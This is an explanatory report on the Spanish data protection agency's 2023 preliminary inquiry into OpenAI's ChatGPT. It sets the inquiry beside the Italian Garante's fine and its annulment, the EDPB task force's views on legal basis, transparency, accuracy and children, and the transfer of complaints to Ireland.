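# The Spanish data protection agency's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI's ChatGPT

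## What Spain announced in April 2023

On 13 April 2023 Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), announced that it had begun investigating OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, over a possible breach of data protection rules. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. *El abordaje de ChatGPT* (García Sánchez, 2023) explains that the chatbot works by calculating which word is most likely to come next, which it learns to do by training on an enormous quantity of text, much of it scraped from websites. Privacy regulators became involved because some of that text is about real people and because users type in details about themselves or others.

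Italy had restricted ChatGPT two weeks before Spain's announcement, and France was examining complaints about it. On the day of the announcement, Europe's data protection authorities agreed to set up a joint group on ChatGPT.

### The law and the agency

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified from it. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A controller must have a legal ground for the processing, tell people what it does with their data, and respond when they ask to see, correct or erase it. OpenAI was the company that answered to the authorities for ChatGPT.

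Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state has one or more independent authorities, which coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which exists to make sure they apply the law consistently. In its action plan for 2025, the AEPD groups a national authority's powers as investigative, corrective, sanctioning, authorising and advisory.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to hand over information, audit it, and obtain access to its premises, equipment and the personal data it holds. It can also order the company to change or stop what it is doing. Fines for the more serious breaches can reach 20 million euros or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

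An inquiry into a chatbot with users all over the world, run by a company in California, was unlike the AEPD's usual work, which is much more modest than that ceiling suggests. The agency received more than 21,000 complaints in 2023, 43% more than the year before, according to its annual report, *Memoria anual 2023*. It fined GSMA, the organiser of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, 200,000 euros for inadequately assessing the risks of facial recognition at the event. It fined Vodafone's Spanish subsidiary for issuing duplicate SIM cards without properly checking who was asking for them. It gave the association of municipalities around Pamplona ten days to prove that it had stopped processing data from rubbish containers that residents opened with an electronic card.

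### Preliminary investigative actions

The AEPD opened *actuaciones previas de investigación*, or preliminary investigative actions. Article 67 of Organic Law 3/2018, the Spanish statute that accompanies the GDPR, provides for this time-limited fact-finding stage, in which inspectors ask questions and collect documents. The agency decides afterwards whether it has grounds for a sanctioning procedure, in which it would accuse a company of a particular infringement and the company would defend itself.

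The agency can begin such actions after a complaint or on its own initiative (*de oficio*), as it did with OpenAI. Two unrelated files illustrate the process. In the first, described in the AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, someone had reported possible violations, and the agency's director instructed its inspection department on 1 June 2022 to start preliminary actions. In the second, the AEPD formally admitted a complaint on 22 March 2023, and its inspectors then began clarifying the facts using their investigative powers under Article 58 of the GDPR.

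Many of these inquiries end without further action. The AEPD describes a group of cases from 2022 in which bike-sharing companies were accused of passing users' data to one another without telling the users or asking for consent. Inspectors found that the companies had fixed the problem before the agency admitted the complaints, and the agency closed the files. The decision to open preliminary actions against OpenAI therefore suggests that the AEPD had questions, but it is weak evidence of what the agency expected to find.

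Some of the coverage was imprecise about this. Silicon's *AEPD Opens Investigation into ChatGPT for Data Protection Violations* called it a "formal investigation", which suggests a later stage than it was. Euronews' headline, *Spain opens an investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT over a potential data breach* (2023), is also misleading, because a "data breach" normally means a leak or a security failure. The AEPD had referred to a possible breach of the rules, which could be almost anything the GDPR covers.

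### From the Italian order to the Spanish announcement

Italy acted first, on 31 March, when its data protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the company believed it was following all privacy laws, as The Standard CIO's *ChatGPT bajo escrutinio e investigación de la UE* (2023) reported.

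In the first week of April the AEPD asked the EDPB to put ChatGPT on the agenda of its next plenary, the meeting of all the national authorities. The request became public on Tuesday 11 April, when the AEPD confirmed it to Reuters. The EDPB would not tell Reuters whether ChatGPT would be on the agenda, saying it could not share information about its meetings. It added that it generally takes no part in national investigations, which are the responsibility of the national authorities.

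The plenary took place online on 13 April. Its main business was a dispute about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. Under "any other business", the Italian authority told the others what it had done about ChatGPT, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). The members discussed the need to exchange information to keep enforcement consistent. They then decided to launch a task force on possible enforcement actions concerning ChatGPT, and the secretariat was to ask the authorities for participants. They also agreed to prepare a mandate for one of the board's expert subgroups to work on generative AI more broadly. The Spanish authority attended the meeting.

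It is hard to say how much of this was Spain's doing. The Standard CIO credited the AEPD with getting ChatGPT onto the agenda, and the agency's own announcement suggests the same, but the minutes do not mention a Spanish request. The two accounts are compatible, since Spain could have asked for the discussion and Italy, as the only authority with an order in force, would naturally have led it. But Europe's regulators were already widely discussing the Italian case, and it may well have reached the plenary without Spain's prompting.

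The EDPB (2023) announced the task force in a couple of sentences at the end of a press release about Facebook, and said its purpose was to cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement actions. National authorities remained responsible for investigations and penalties. In its annual report, the AEPD later described the task force as coordinating the "expedientes sancionadores locales" (local sanctioning files) that authorities had opened. This is probably loose wording rather than a sign that Spain had moved from preliminary actions to a sanctioning procedure, since the phrase covers every authority in the group and the AEPD had announced nothing beyond the preliminary stage.

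Any of these authorities could act alone. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, which puts one national authority in the lead, did not apply because OpenAI had a representative in Europe but no establishment there.

The French authority, the CNIL, opened a "review procedure" on 13 April to look into five complaints about ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023). One came from a member of parliament, Eric Bothorel, who alleged possible breaches of the GDPR. The CNIL was responding to complaints, whereas Spain had opened its file on its own initiative. At about the same time, the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer.

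### The text of the announcement

The AEPD's press release is short. Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023) reproduced most of it in Spanish and King (2023) gave much of it in English, along with the tweet in which the agency announced the news. In substance it runs as follows:

- The agency has opened preliminary investigative actions against OpenAI, on its own initiative, for a possible breach of "la normativa", the rules.
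- It supports innovative technologies such as artificial intelligence, provided that they fully respect the law in force.
- The week before, it had asked the EDPB to discuss ChatGPT, because global processing that may significantly affect people's rights calls for harmonised and coordinated action at European level under the GDPR.
- The EDPB has now created a task force, and the AEPD will act in parallel: as a national authority with its own powers, and together with its European counterparts.

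In its announcement, the agency does not cite any article of the GDPR that OpenAI may have broken or describe any defect in ChatGPT. It also does not say whether its concern is the text OpenAI used for training, users' conversations with the chatbot, or what the chatbot writes about people. It mentions the GDPR by name only as the framework for European coordination. Gizmodo's *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force* reported at the time that Spain had revealed its investigation "without providing specific details".

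The AEPD did not say in April 2023 that it was asking the four questions that later accounts tend to attach to its inquiry: whether OpenAI had a legal basis for processing the data, whether it told people enough, whether ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate, and whether it protected children. Those questions come from the Italian case and from the report that the EDPB's task force published in 2024. Since the AEPD joined the task force, it is reasonable to suppose that it asked about the same things.

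*Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023) attributes the task force to suspicions that OpenAI was using people's data to train its models. That was one of the Italian authority's concerns, but it does not appear as a reason in the EDPB's minutes or the Spanish release.

The closest list of concerns with a Spanish connection came from a different body, the Ibero-American Network of Data Protection Authorities, for which the AEPD provides the permanent secretariat. On 8 May the network announced its own coordinated action on ChatGPT, with the AEPD to act as its link to the EDPB. DataGuidance (2023), in *International*, summarised the network's concerns: the legal basis for processing, people's rights over their data, transfers to third parties without authorisation, weak age controls and doubtful security. The list overlaps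 heavily with Italy's, and the AEPD presumably knew it well. However, it describes the network's initiative and is not a record of the questions that Spanish inspectors put to OpenAI.

### An inquiry without a suspension

ChatGPT stayed available in Spain throughout. Silicon noted that the authorities there had not restricted or banned OpenAI, unlike in Italy. The AEPD had the same corrective powers as the Garante. García Sánchez writes that it had not used its power to block the service temporarily and adds, without quoting the agency, that it had not ruled this out. The AEPD has issued urgent orders in other cases. In 2024 it ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, to stop processing personal data in Spain, and it barred Meta from launching planned election features there.

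The most cautious official advice in Spain came from Catalonia, which has a separate authority for its public bodies, the APDCAT. On 21 April, the APDCAT warned of "significant doubts" about the personal information that ChatGPT handles, including sensitive information and information about minors. According to García Sánchez, it recommended that the regional government, town councils, schools and universities not use ChatGPT in any public service involving personal data until the EDPB had taken a position. The recommendation did not apply to private users.

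The AEPD never publicly criticised the Italian order, but it indicated that it preferred another route. Its spokesperson wrote to Reuters that processing on a global scale that may significantly affect people's rights requires "coordinated decisions at European level". The agency did not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to infer. ChatGPT is one product, so OpenAI's handling of personal data affects people in every member state at once. If thirty authorities each issue their own order, the company faces thirty sets of demands, and people's protection depends on where they live. Requirements could differ even between Italy and Spain, since Italy's conditions for letting ChatGPT back in used 13 as the minimum age, while in Spain a child can consent to the processing of their data only from 14.

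A source on the EDPB told Reuters, in remarks that Silicon repeated, that the members wanted to align their positions and aimed at transparent policies, not at "punishing" OpenAI, and that this would take time. Italy's order had brought results much faster. Within a week OpenAI was meeting the Garante and promising changes, and by 12 April it had a list of conditions to meet by the end of the month. The AEPD could be patient partly because any fix OpenAI made under Italian pressure might also reach Spanish users. After the Italian decision, OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it complied with EU rules.

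CECU, a federation of consumer organisations, was among those who welcomed the inquiry. In a statement on 14 April, CECU (2023) argued that ChatGPT had spread too quickly, without any risk analysis to protect consumers. It cited the open letter from experts and executives asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. It also cited the death of a man in Belgium who had taken his own life, apparently after intensive conversations with a chatbot, though CECU did not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT. The European Union was negotiating a law on artificial intelligence, but CECU expected it to take years to come into effect, and manipulation and disinformation were already risks. Anabel Arias, its digital rights specialist, said that public authorities should therefore step in and apply the precautionary principle.

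Very little of CECU's complaint is about personal data. CECU complained of an "absence of regulation", yet the AEPD could open its inquiry only because the GDPR was already in force, and the GDPR gave it no general mandate to decide whether a chatbot was manipulative or had spread too fast. CECU was hoping for something broader than a data protection inquiry could deliver. It called the inquiry a necessary first step and asked the AEPD to involve civil society in examining the risks, but the agency mentioned only its European counterparts in its announcement.

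## Legal basis, transparency, accuracy and children: what other inquiries found

Italy's inquiry into ChatGPT ended in a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026. The court ruled that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had lost the power to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The Garante's findings therefore have no legal force. They are still relevant to the Spanish inquiry because the Garante was examining the same product at the same time under the same law.

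### The Italian case from order to annulment

The case began with a bug. On 20 March 2023 some users of ChatGPT saw the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own, and the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers may also have been visible. OpenAI reported the incident to the authority in Ireland, where it was about to set up a subsidiary. It did not report it to the Garante, although the bug may have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy. The Garante learned of it from the press. The main dates that follow come from its final decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), and from the court's judgment:

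- **30 March 2023:** The Garante adopts its temporary limitation, citing poor information, no legal basis for training, inaccurate statements about people and no age checks.
- **11 April 2023:** It agrees to suspend the limitation if OpenAI meets nine conditions, seven of them by 30 April.
- **28 April 2023:** OpenAI reports that it has met those seven, and ChatGPT returns to Italy.
- **26 January 2024:** The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of several infringements.
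- **2 November 2024:** It adopts its decision, which it publishes on 20 December. It fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.
- **18 March 2026:** The court annuls the decision.

According to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), the fine came to 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. Part of it was for two failures outside the four questions. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March bug, and it had mishandled an earlier information campaign, which was one of the nine conditions. For the campaign, OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

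OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) considered only which authority was competent. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU, which made Ireland the lead authority. This was three weeks after the Garante had brought its accusations and almost nine months before it decided on them. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by 15 February and had to send Ireland only those that were continuing.

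The court disagreed and, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, held that a pending case passes entirely to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. It added that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the merits of a case to determine who was entitled to examine them. The court accepted that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully. It noted that other national authorities, which it did not name, had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

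Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, legal scholars cited by PPC Land (2026), point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI welcomed the ruling and said it remained committed to respecting users' privacy, according to Deep News' *Italian Court Reverses €15 Million Privacy Fine Against ChatGPT Developer OpenAI*. The 2023 order had already changed the product. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training, as the Cross-Border Data Forum notes.

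Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an inquiry into OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint that the company had used personal information without consent. The inquiry closed with findings in 2026. Canadian privacy law relies much more heavily on consent than the GDPR does, so a Canadian finding on legal basis cannot easily be applied to Spain.

The other main European document is the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, which the EDPB's task force published on 23 May 2024. It covers investigations between November 2022 and February 2024, and the law firm William Fry quotes it as offering "preliminary views".

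### Legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds on which a company can process personal data. Few of them are realistic options for a company that trains a chatbot on text from the web. It has no contract with most of the people who appear in the text, and it usually cannot identify them to ask for consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, explain that posting something online does not count as consenting to its use for training.

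The remaining legal basis is "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data without consent when its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* says OpenAI relies on it both for scraped text and for what users type or upload.

The task force divided the processing into five stages: collecting the training data, preparing it (for example by filtering), training the model, handling prompts and outputs, and training the model further on those prompts. The division is useful because the stages affect different people. Scraped text is largely about people who have never dealt with OpenAI, while prompts come from users, whom the company can inform and who can opt out.

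To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to pass a test with three parts:

1. It has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no equally effective but less intrusive method would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

A chatbot developer should pass the first part of the legitimate interest test fairly easily, since the EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant may be a legitimate interest. It is harder to show that the processing is necessary. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because the model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. More than 99% of the data for the first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. OpenAI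 said it had left out sites with large volumes of personal data.

This is a reasonable argument for using some personal data, but it does not show how much OpenAI needed. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB suggests that developers collect data more selectively instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, and consider using artificial or pseudonymised data.

The scale of scraping counts most heavily against a developer in the balancing exercise. People often do not know that a company has collected their data, and the company cannot easily remove the data once a model is trained. The task force said that OpenAI should take people's reasonable expectations into account. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the task force also called for measures to delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training.

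The Garante never carried out this balancing exercise. It found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis by 30 November 2022, the day it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's first draft of a data protection impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023. Its written assessment of legitimate interests was undated, and the company later said it had completed the first draft of that assessment on the same day.

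OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered the service and started using it. The Garante rejected this because the GDPR applies once a company offers a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had put a free chatbot online that anyone there could use. The Garante seems right, since on OpenAI's reading a company could launch a service worldwide and postpone its obligations until the service became popular.

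The finding, however, concerns timing and documentation. The Garante left open whether legitimate interests can justify training ChatGPT, and sent that question to Ireland. Its April 2023 conditions had named consent and legitimate interests as the two acceptable grounds for training on users' data.

A further problem is that a company scraping the web at scale will inevitably collect sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation unless a specific exemption applies. One exemption covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The task force read this narrowly, requiring that the person clearly intended to make the information public, and not just that it is publicly accessible. A newspaper article about someone's illness would not normally qualify.

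The EDPB has since said it considers that the reasoning in *GC and Others*, a case about Google's search engine, can be relevant to developers that collect sensitive data incidentally, provided that they take measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applied to the search engine's operator within the limits of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Developers would have to show each time that this reasoning applies to them.

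The board set out its general position on legitimate interests in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, three days before the Garante published its decision. The opinion covers AI models in general, whereas the task force had given preliminary views on a single product. The board accepted that developing a chatbot can serve a legitimate interest and explained how to assess necessity and balance. It also warned that scraping without sufficient safeguards can seriously affect people, because developers collect so much data and do so indiscriminately. The opinion was favourable to OpenAI in principle, but whether the company could rely on legitimate interests depended on its safeguards.

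In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to expressly name legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI development. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB still applied the existing Articles 6 and 9.

### Transparency

Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that a company collects from the person it concerns, such as what users type into ChatGPT. Article 14 covers data that the company gets from elsewhere, such as scraped text. Under both, the company must tell people who it is, why it is using their data and what rights they have, and Article 12 requires it to do so clearly.

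In the task force's view, OpenAI had to tell users clearly that it might use their conversations for training, even though they could opt out.

The task force recognised that it is "usually not practicable or possible to inform each data subject" whose data OpenAI had scraped (quoted in Verdict, 2024). Article 14 exempts companies from informing people individually when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that uses the exemption must still protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public.

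The EDPB uses two examples to show when a developer must contact people individually about collecting their data. A developer that collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, must contact each of them. One that collects twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers, from perhaps millions of people, does not have to. So the more indiscriminately a company scrapes, the easier it is to justify not telling people individually. The EDPB partly offsets this by asking for a detailed public notice, with as full a list of sources as possible, and by expecting other safeguards.

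According to the Garante, OpenAI was far from meeting even the basic requirements in March 2023. Its privacy policy was available only in English, and people signing up could not read it before entering their details. The policy covered only users' data and did not mention the use of personal data to train the models. OpenAI argued that it had told users about training by saying it used their content to "improve" its services. The Garante replied that nobody would guess from such a common phrase that their conversations might help train a new kind of AI.

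To show that it had informed people who did not use ChatGPT, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 blog posts, research papers and other documents it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have looked for them. It also saw a tension between OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised it and its expectation that the general public had been reading its research.

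This is probably the most solid of the Garante's findings on the four questions, since anyone could check it against the policy that was online on 30 March. Its legal weakness is that the Garante found a breach of Article 13 for both users and non-users, although Article 14 covers data that a company has not obtained from the person. OpenAI's grounds of challenge included Article 14(5), which contains the disproportionate-effort exemption, but the court did not rule on that ground.

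### Accuracy

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong.

This is difficult for a language model, which produces likely text and, as OpenAI told the Garante, does not look things up in a database. If someone asks when a little-known person was born, the model can produce a plausible date even if the correct one was not in its training data, because it has learned from thousands of biographies that a date follows the words "was born on". In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a false date of birth.

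The task force acknowledged that OpenAI processes the data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But people are likely to take what ChatGPT writes as true, including claims about other people. The task force therefore wanted OpenAI to explain how the system produces text and how unreliable it can be. It considered such warnings helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

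A warning can make the reader more sceptical, but it does not correct the false statement. It also does little for the person the statement is about, who may never see the conversation. If a warning were enough to meet the accuracy principle, a company could comply without improving accuracy.

Besides citing its warnings, OpenAI said in its defence in Italy that it removed unreliable sites from its training data, used human reviewers to make false answers less likely, and had one of the lowest error rates among comparable services. Anyone could ask it to correct a false statement about them. OpenAI would then try to do so with additional training and, if that failed, would stop ChatGPT from giving out information about that person.

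Blocking someone's information in this way prevents the false statement from spreading but does not correct it. The Garante had accepted a similar remedy in April 2023, when it allowed deletion where correction was technically impossible.

The Garante made no final finding on accuracy and did not fine OpenAI for information ChatGPT made up. It regarded the problem as continuing after February 2024, so it sent that part of the file to Ireland, as Chiara explains. His opening summary nevertheless lists accuracy among the breaches behind the fine.

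In its 2026 draft, the EDPB repeats that a model's output must respect the accuracy principle when it contains personal data. It recommends that developers use reliable sources, record when they collected the data and check samples for errors. These steps would reduce the false statements that a model learns, but would do much less to prevent it from generating new ones by combining true statements.

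### Children

William Fry lists the task force's subjects as lawfulness, fairness, accuracy, transparency and people's rights over their data. The task force did not give children a separate heading. The Italian case is the main European source on children.

Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. The default is 16, but countries can lower it to as young as 13, and Spain has set it at 14. The article applies only where a company relies on consent. Articles 24 and 25 require a company to build suitable safeguards into its processing whatever its legal basis.

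Before the Italian order, OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI verified neither age nor permission. Its only measure aimed at children under 13 was an email address for reporting that such a child had supplied personal data. The Garante was concerned that children would receive answers unsuited to their development.

OpenAI replied that it did not aim ChatGPT at minors, that it filtered violent and sexual content for all users, and that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required it to verify ages. It also argued that Article 8 was irrelevant because it provided the service under a contract and did not rely on consent.

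The Garante accepted that last point and dropped the Article 8 charge, but concluded that OpenAI could not show its contracts with teenagers were valid. OpenAI's own terms required a teenager to have a parent's permission to enter into a valid contract, and the company had no means of checking for that permission. The Garante found a breach of Articles 24 and 25, and did not accept the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks as an excuse.

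OpenAI first responded in April 2023 by asking new users for their date of birth, but a child can easily lie. That September it told the Garante that it would use Yoti, an age-verification company. The system it eventually described let users prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti put the error of its selfie estimates at 1.79 years, which is large for a system meant to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds.

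These measures might not have fully satisfied the AEPD. OpenAI offered users across Europe its form for objecting to training, but it adopted the Yoti age checks only in Italy. Its minimum age of 13 was also below 14, the age at which children in Spain can consent to the processing of their data. By the Garante's reasoning, however, this difference alone would not have put OpenAI in breach in Spain, because the age of 14 applies to consent and OpenAI was relying on a contract. The AEPD would have had to argue, as the Garante did, that OpenAI had failed to build in adequate protection for children.

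## OpenAI's move to Ireland and the complaints sent there

The AEPD could have put that argument to OpenAI directly until 15 February 2024. On that date OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became the company responsible for ChatGPT in Europe, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead authority. Other national authorities then began sending complaints about OpenAI to the DPC.

### How the one-stop-shop works

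The one-stop-shop gives a company that operates across the EU one main regulator instead of about thirty. It works in four steps:

1. The authorities identify the company's "main establishment". For a company with establishments in several member states, Article 4(16) of the GDPR defines this as its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU establishments decides why and how to process the data, and has the power to put those decisions into effect, that one counts instead. A company with a single EU establishment does not need this test.
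2. They check that the processing is cross-border. Under Article 4(23), it is cross-border if it forms part of the activities of establishments in more than one member state. Processing by a company with a single establishment also qualifies if it substantially affects people in more than one member state, or is likely to.
3. The authority of the country with the main or single establishment becomes the lead authority under Article 56(1).
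4. The lead authority investigates and, under Article 60, sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. These include any authority that received a complaint or whose residents the processing substantially affects. They have four weeks to object, and the EDPB settles any dispute that remains.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, which was OpenAI's position in 2023.

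Article 66 of Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 requires the AEPD to examine whether it is competent to handle a case, and whether the case is national or cross-border, before it admits a complaint or starts preliminary investigative actions. If it is not the lead authority, it must send the complaint to the one that is and provisionally close its own file.

### From a Dublin office to a European controller

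OpenAI was already treating Ireland as its European base when it reported the March 2023 bug to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). It met the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, gave the number of people affected in each country, and assumed that the DPC would pass this on. The DPC sent OpenAI questions on 13 April, the day of Spain's announcement, and received answers two weeks later.

OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary a few days after the bug. According to the Garante, incorporating earlier would not have been enough, because registering a company is only a formality and an establishment has to be a real operation with a lasting purpose. The Garante concluded that OpenAI should have notified the authority of every country whose residents the bug had affected.

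OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. It later emailed European users that OpenAI Ireland Limited would provide ChatGPT in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from 15 February 2024, as ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported. The Irish company would also become the official controller of their data. The company legally responsible for European users therefore changed on 15 February, but the Dublin office had already been open for about five months. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* is imprecise in saying that OpenAI had no office in the EU until that date.

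### Who kept the earlier conduct

The move left open which authority should deal with OpenAI's earlier conduct. Several authorities had sent OpenAI a shared questionnaire, and national investigations were still going on when the EDPB's ChatGPT task force reported in May 2024, three months after the move, according to The Decoder.

The Garante based its split between finished and continuing breaches on its reading of the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. Under that opinion, pending cases must move to the new lead authority, but the earlier authority's work remains valid and the new one can use the evidence it gathered. The Garante applied the transfer requirement only to continuing breaches. It counted a breach as continuing if one act or omission lasted over time, or if the company repeated essentially the same act, a distinction it took from the European Court of Human Rights.

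On this reading, Italy kept jurisdiction over OpenAI's failure to report the March bug because that infringement was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed on 23 March 2023. Italy also kept jurisdiction over the missing paperwork on the legal basis for training, but left Ireland to decide whether that basis was valid because the training was still going on. When it announced the fine in December 2024, the Garante (2024) said it had forwarded the file so that the DPC could continue investigating any ongoing infringements.

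The distinction is logical but awkward to apply, because two authorities would rule on the legal basis for the same training. The court in Rome rejected the distinction.

The task force and the Garante both assumed that national authorities could still pursue at least some conduct from before 15 February 2024, but the Rome court's reading would have left them only the cases they had already decided. An Italian judgment does not bind the AEPD or the Spanish courts. If they read Opinion 8/2019 the same way, however, the AEPD had only ten months after announcing its inquiry to reach a final decision.

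### Three complaints that went to Dublin

One of the complaints sent to Ireland came from the Netherlands and concerned OpenAI's training data. On 17 June 2023 a person with an OpenAI account asked the company for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model. They also asked for its legal ground for using the data and the names of the third parties it had obtained their data from or shared it with. They were dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October.

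The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland on 2 April 2024, although the request dated from before OpenAI had an establishment in the EU. The transfer fits the Garante's approach, since the user was still waiting for a satisfactory answer. Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to OpenAI on 25 September, almost six months after receiving the file, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025).

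OpenAI then gave the user a copy of the personal data it held, along with information about how it trained its models, whom it had shared the data with and how long it kept it. The user replied that their data was still not easily accessible and raised their right to object to its use for training. On 4 November OpenAI explained what it could and could not do:

- Its training data is unstructured. It does not link pieces of information to particular people, and there is no index, like a search engine's, for finding everything about someone.
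- It can search for a specific identifier that it has verified, such as an email address. This would not find every piece of information about the person.
- It had searched for the user's verified email address and found no instances of it.
- It would filter the user's verified personal data out of future training and would not train on content from their account.

News articles and forum posts about a person often name them without giving their email address, so finding no match for the address is only weak evidence that the person is absent from the training data.

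The DPC considered that OpenAI had now supplied what the user had asked for. It asked the user to say if they disagreed, received no reply, and treated the complaint as withdrawn, as Irish law allows. It recorded the outcome on 9 May 2025, 19 months after the original complaint.

The settlement was a reasonable way to end one person's dispute, and the promise to filter their data may have been worth more to them than a ruling. But it meant the DPC did not have to decide whether a company satisfies the right of access when it cannot search its training data by person. It also did not test the strict general position the task force had taken a year earlier, that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" (quoted by The Decoder).

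The complaint that noyb filed in Austria on 29 April 2024 tests it more directly, because it concerns something OpenAI said it could not do. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the unnamed "public figure" behind the complaint (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop this and the company told him it was impossible. It also did not tell him what data had led to the false date or where that data came from.

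In Italy, OpenAI had offered to block information about people when it could not correct a false statement about them. The two positions may be compatible. OpenAI also told the Garante that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information except about public figures, and it may have been unwilling to remove a public figure from ChatGPT altogether because of one wrong date.

The Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and warned that, if conciliation failed, the complaint would go to Ireland, where OpenAI had its main establishment. noyb asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. In June, OpenAI answered Schrems's request for access to his data, but noyb thought the answer was still incomplete. The authority decided on 6 September that the case did not fall under its sole jurisdiction, and on 20 January 2025 the complaint reached one of the Irish DPC's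 complaint-handling units. These dates come from noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed the case as pending in late 2025, about 19 months after noyb filed the complaint.

Neither of these complaints went through Spain. A complaint about Meta is the best public illustration of what the AEPD does when Ireland leads. On 6 June 2024 someone complained to the agency that Meta was about to start training AI on its users' data without a valid legal basis. Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June. The complainant asked for an urgent order under Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows an authority other than the lead one to take temporary measures on its own territory in exceptional circumstances.

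The AEPD provisionally closed its file on 26 June and sent the complaint to the DPC. The AEPD does not explain in its later resolution why it made no urgent order. There was probably little need for one, because the DPC had asked Meta that month to pause the training and Meta had agreed. Authorities from thirteen other countries registered as concerned in the case.

In April 2025 the DPC shared a preliminary draft proposing to dismiss the complaint. There was no infringement to find because Meta had never carried out the processing it had planned for June 2024. The AEPD forwarded the draft to the complainant, who objected that Meta had since resumed its plans and launched its AI assistant in the EU on 19 March 2025. The DPC still considered only the original complaint, and the other authorities accepted its decision.

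The complainant had suggested filing an updated complaint as an alternative. The AEPD sent the updated complaint to Dublin on 14 August 2025 and provisionally closed its own file on it too. The process was starting again fourteen months after the person first complained, but the new complaint concerned processing that was actually taking place.

The AEPD mostly passed documents back and forth, but it did adopt the final dismissal itself, as Article 60(8) requires of the authority that received the complaint. This helps the complainant, who can challenge the dismissal before the Audiencia Nacional, a court in Madrid. The Dutch user, whose case ended in a settlement that the DPC recorded, would have had to apply to the Irish High Court.

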